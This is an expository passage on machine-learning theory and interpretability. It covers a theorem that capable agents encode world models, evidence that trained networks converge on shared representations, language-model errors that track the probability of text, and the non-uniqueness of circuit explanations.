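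The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and with transition probabilities that do not change. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. For every goal with up to n successive steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. It can press a red button, after which the door must open at most k times in ten pushes, or a blue button, after which the door must open more than k times.

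| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | blue |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | blue |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | red |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | red |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from blue to red at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for the door. If it may fall 40 per cent short of the best chance, it could still choose blue at 7 but not at 8, so the estimate would be at most 0.8. In general, if p is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

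√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without having learned about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The best next step can be the same under very different probabilities, so such an agent's choices reveal nothing definite about them. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although every agent failed completely at some goals. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

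Several objections limit what the theorem implies about the inside of a network:

- Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a world model. The agent may not use one to plan. An enormous table of the right action for every goal would also pass, so the theorem constrains an agent's function and leaves its algorithm open.
- The goals in the proof are close to questions about probabilities. An agent that does well on "at most seven times in ten" for every number and every action has practically been tested on the probabilities themselves. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but success on an ordinary benchmark does not establish the same thing.
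- Real environments are partly hidden, and many agents choose at random some of the time. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

A low next-token loss does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it does not guarantee any minimum level of success at goals. The theorem is more relevant to models trained to complete long tasks, if they succeed across a wide range of goals.

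### Convergence in practice

Trained networks are often more alike than these proofs require. Roeder and colleagues found that the final vectors of separately trained models became more linearly related as the data and models grew. Schiffman's small transformers shared subspaces even though their weights were nearly unrelated.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and others (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one representation of the world. They compared models by checking whether the same items are close neighbours in each. For instance, if a vision model places a photograph of a lake near one of a river, a language model that agrees with it will place their captions near each other too. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. Huh and others suggest that a model that must do many tasks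 has fewer solutions available, and that larger models are better able to find the shared one.

The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and others leave open whether that is high. They also acknowledge that developers tend to build similar systems, which could make the models alike for reasons unrelated to the world. Gröger and others (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even without a real match. After they corrected for this, most of the agreement in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

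The remaining agreement is about what networks represent, and it does not show that they compute by the same steps. The clock and pizza networks started from the same circular representation and still produced different logits.

### Errors that follow the probability of text

Next-token training also affects the mistakes that language models make. McCoy, Yao and others (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They gave GPT-4 sentences in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It decoded 51 per cent correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable.

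Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the letters are 100 times as likely given the right sentence as given a similar, more ordinary one, but the ordinary one is 1,000 times as common in text. A model that applies the rule will give the ordinary sentence 10 times the probability of the right one. The experiment does not show that GPT-4 performs this calculation, but it does show that researchers can use the training objective to predict where a model will fail, without examining its activations.

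In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and others tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. It writes out long intermediate steps and had further training on solving problems. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it needed fewer intermediate steps in those cases. Extra training on a different objective therefore weakened the pattern but didn't remove it. Current models are several generations newer, so the size of the effect in o1 is a poor guide to its size in them.

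### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers can look inside a network to learn what the loss does not determine, but more than one answer may pass their tests. For example, a small network could use two separate paths to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One path computes "a or b" and subtracts "a and b". The other adds "a without b" to "b without a". The network adds the two results, which gives 0 or 2, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

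If researchers remove either path, the other still gives every answer correctly. Each path is therefore sufficient, and a search that stops at the first working circuit will return whichever path it finds first. Neither path is necessary, so a test that also requires necessity would reject both, even though the intact network uses both.

Méloux and others (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of ambiguity throughout small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit often had more than one valid interpretation. When they instead started from an algorithm and searched the activations for it, several algorithms matched the same network, and the same algorithm matched different parts of it.

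Larger networks have far more possible circuits, too many to list, so when one explanation passes the usual tests, others that no one has looked for may pass them too. Méloux and others suggest that a unique explanation may not always be needed. For someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour, an explanation may be enough if it lets them do so reliably. Showing that the network uses one particular algorithm requires stricter tests, such as interventions whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.
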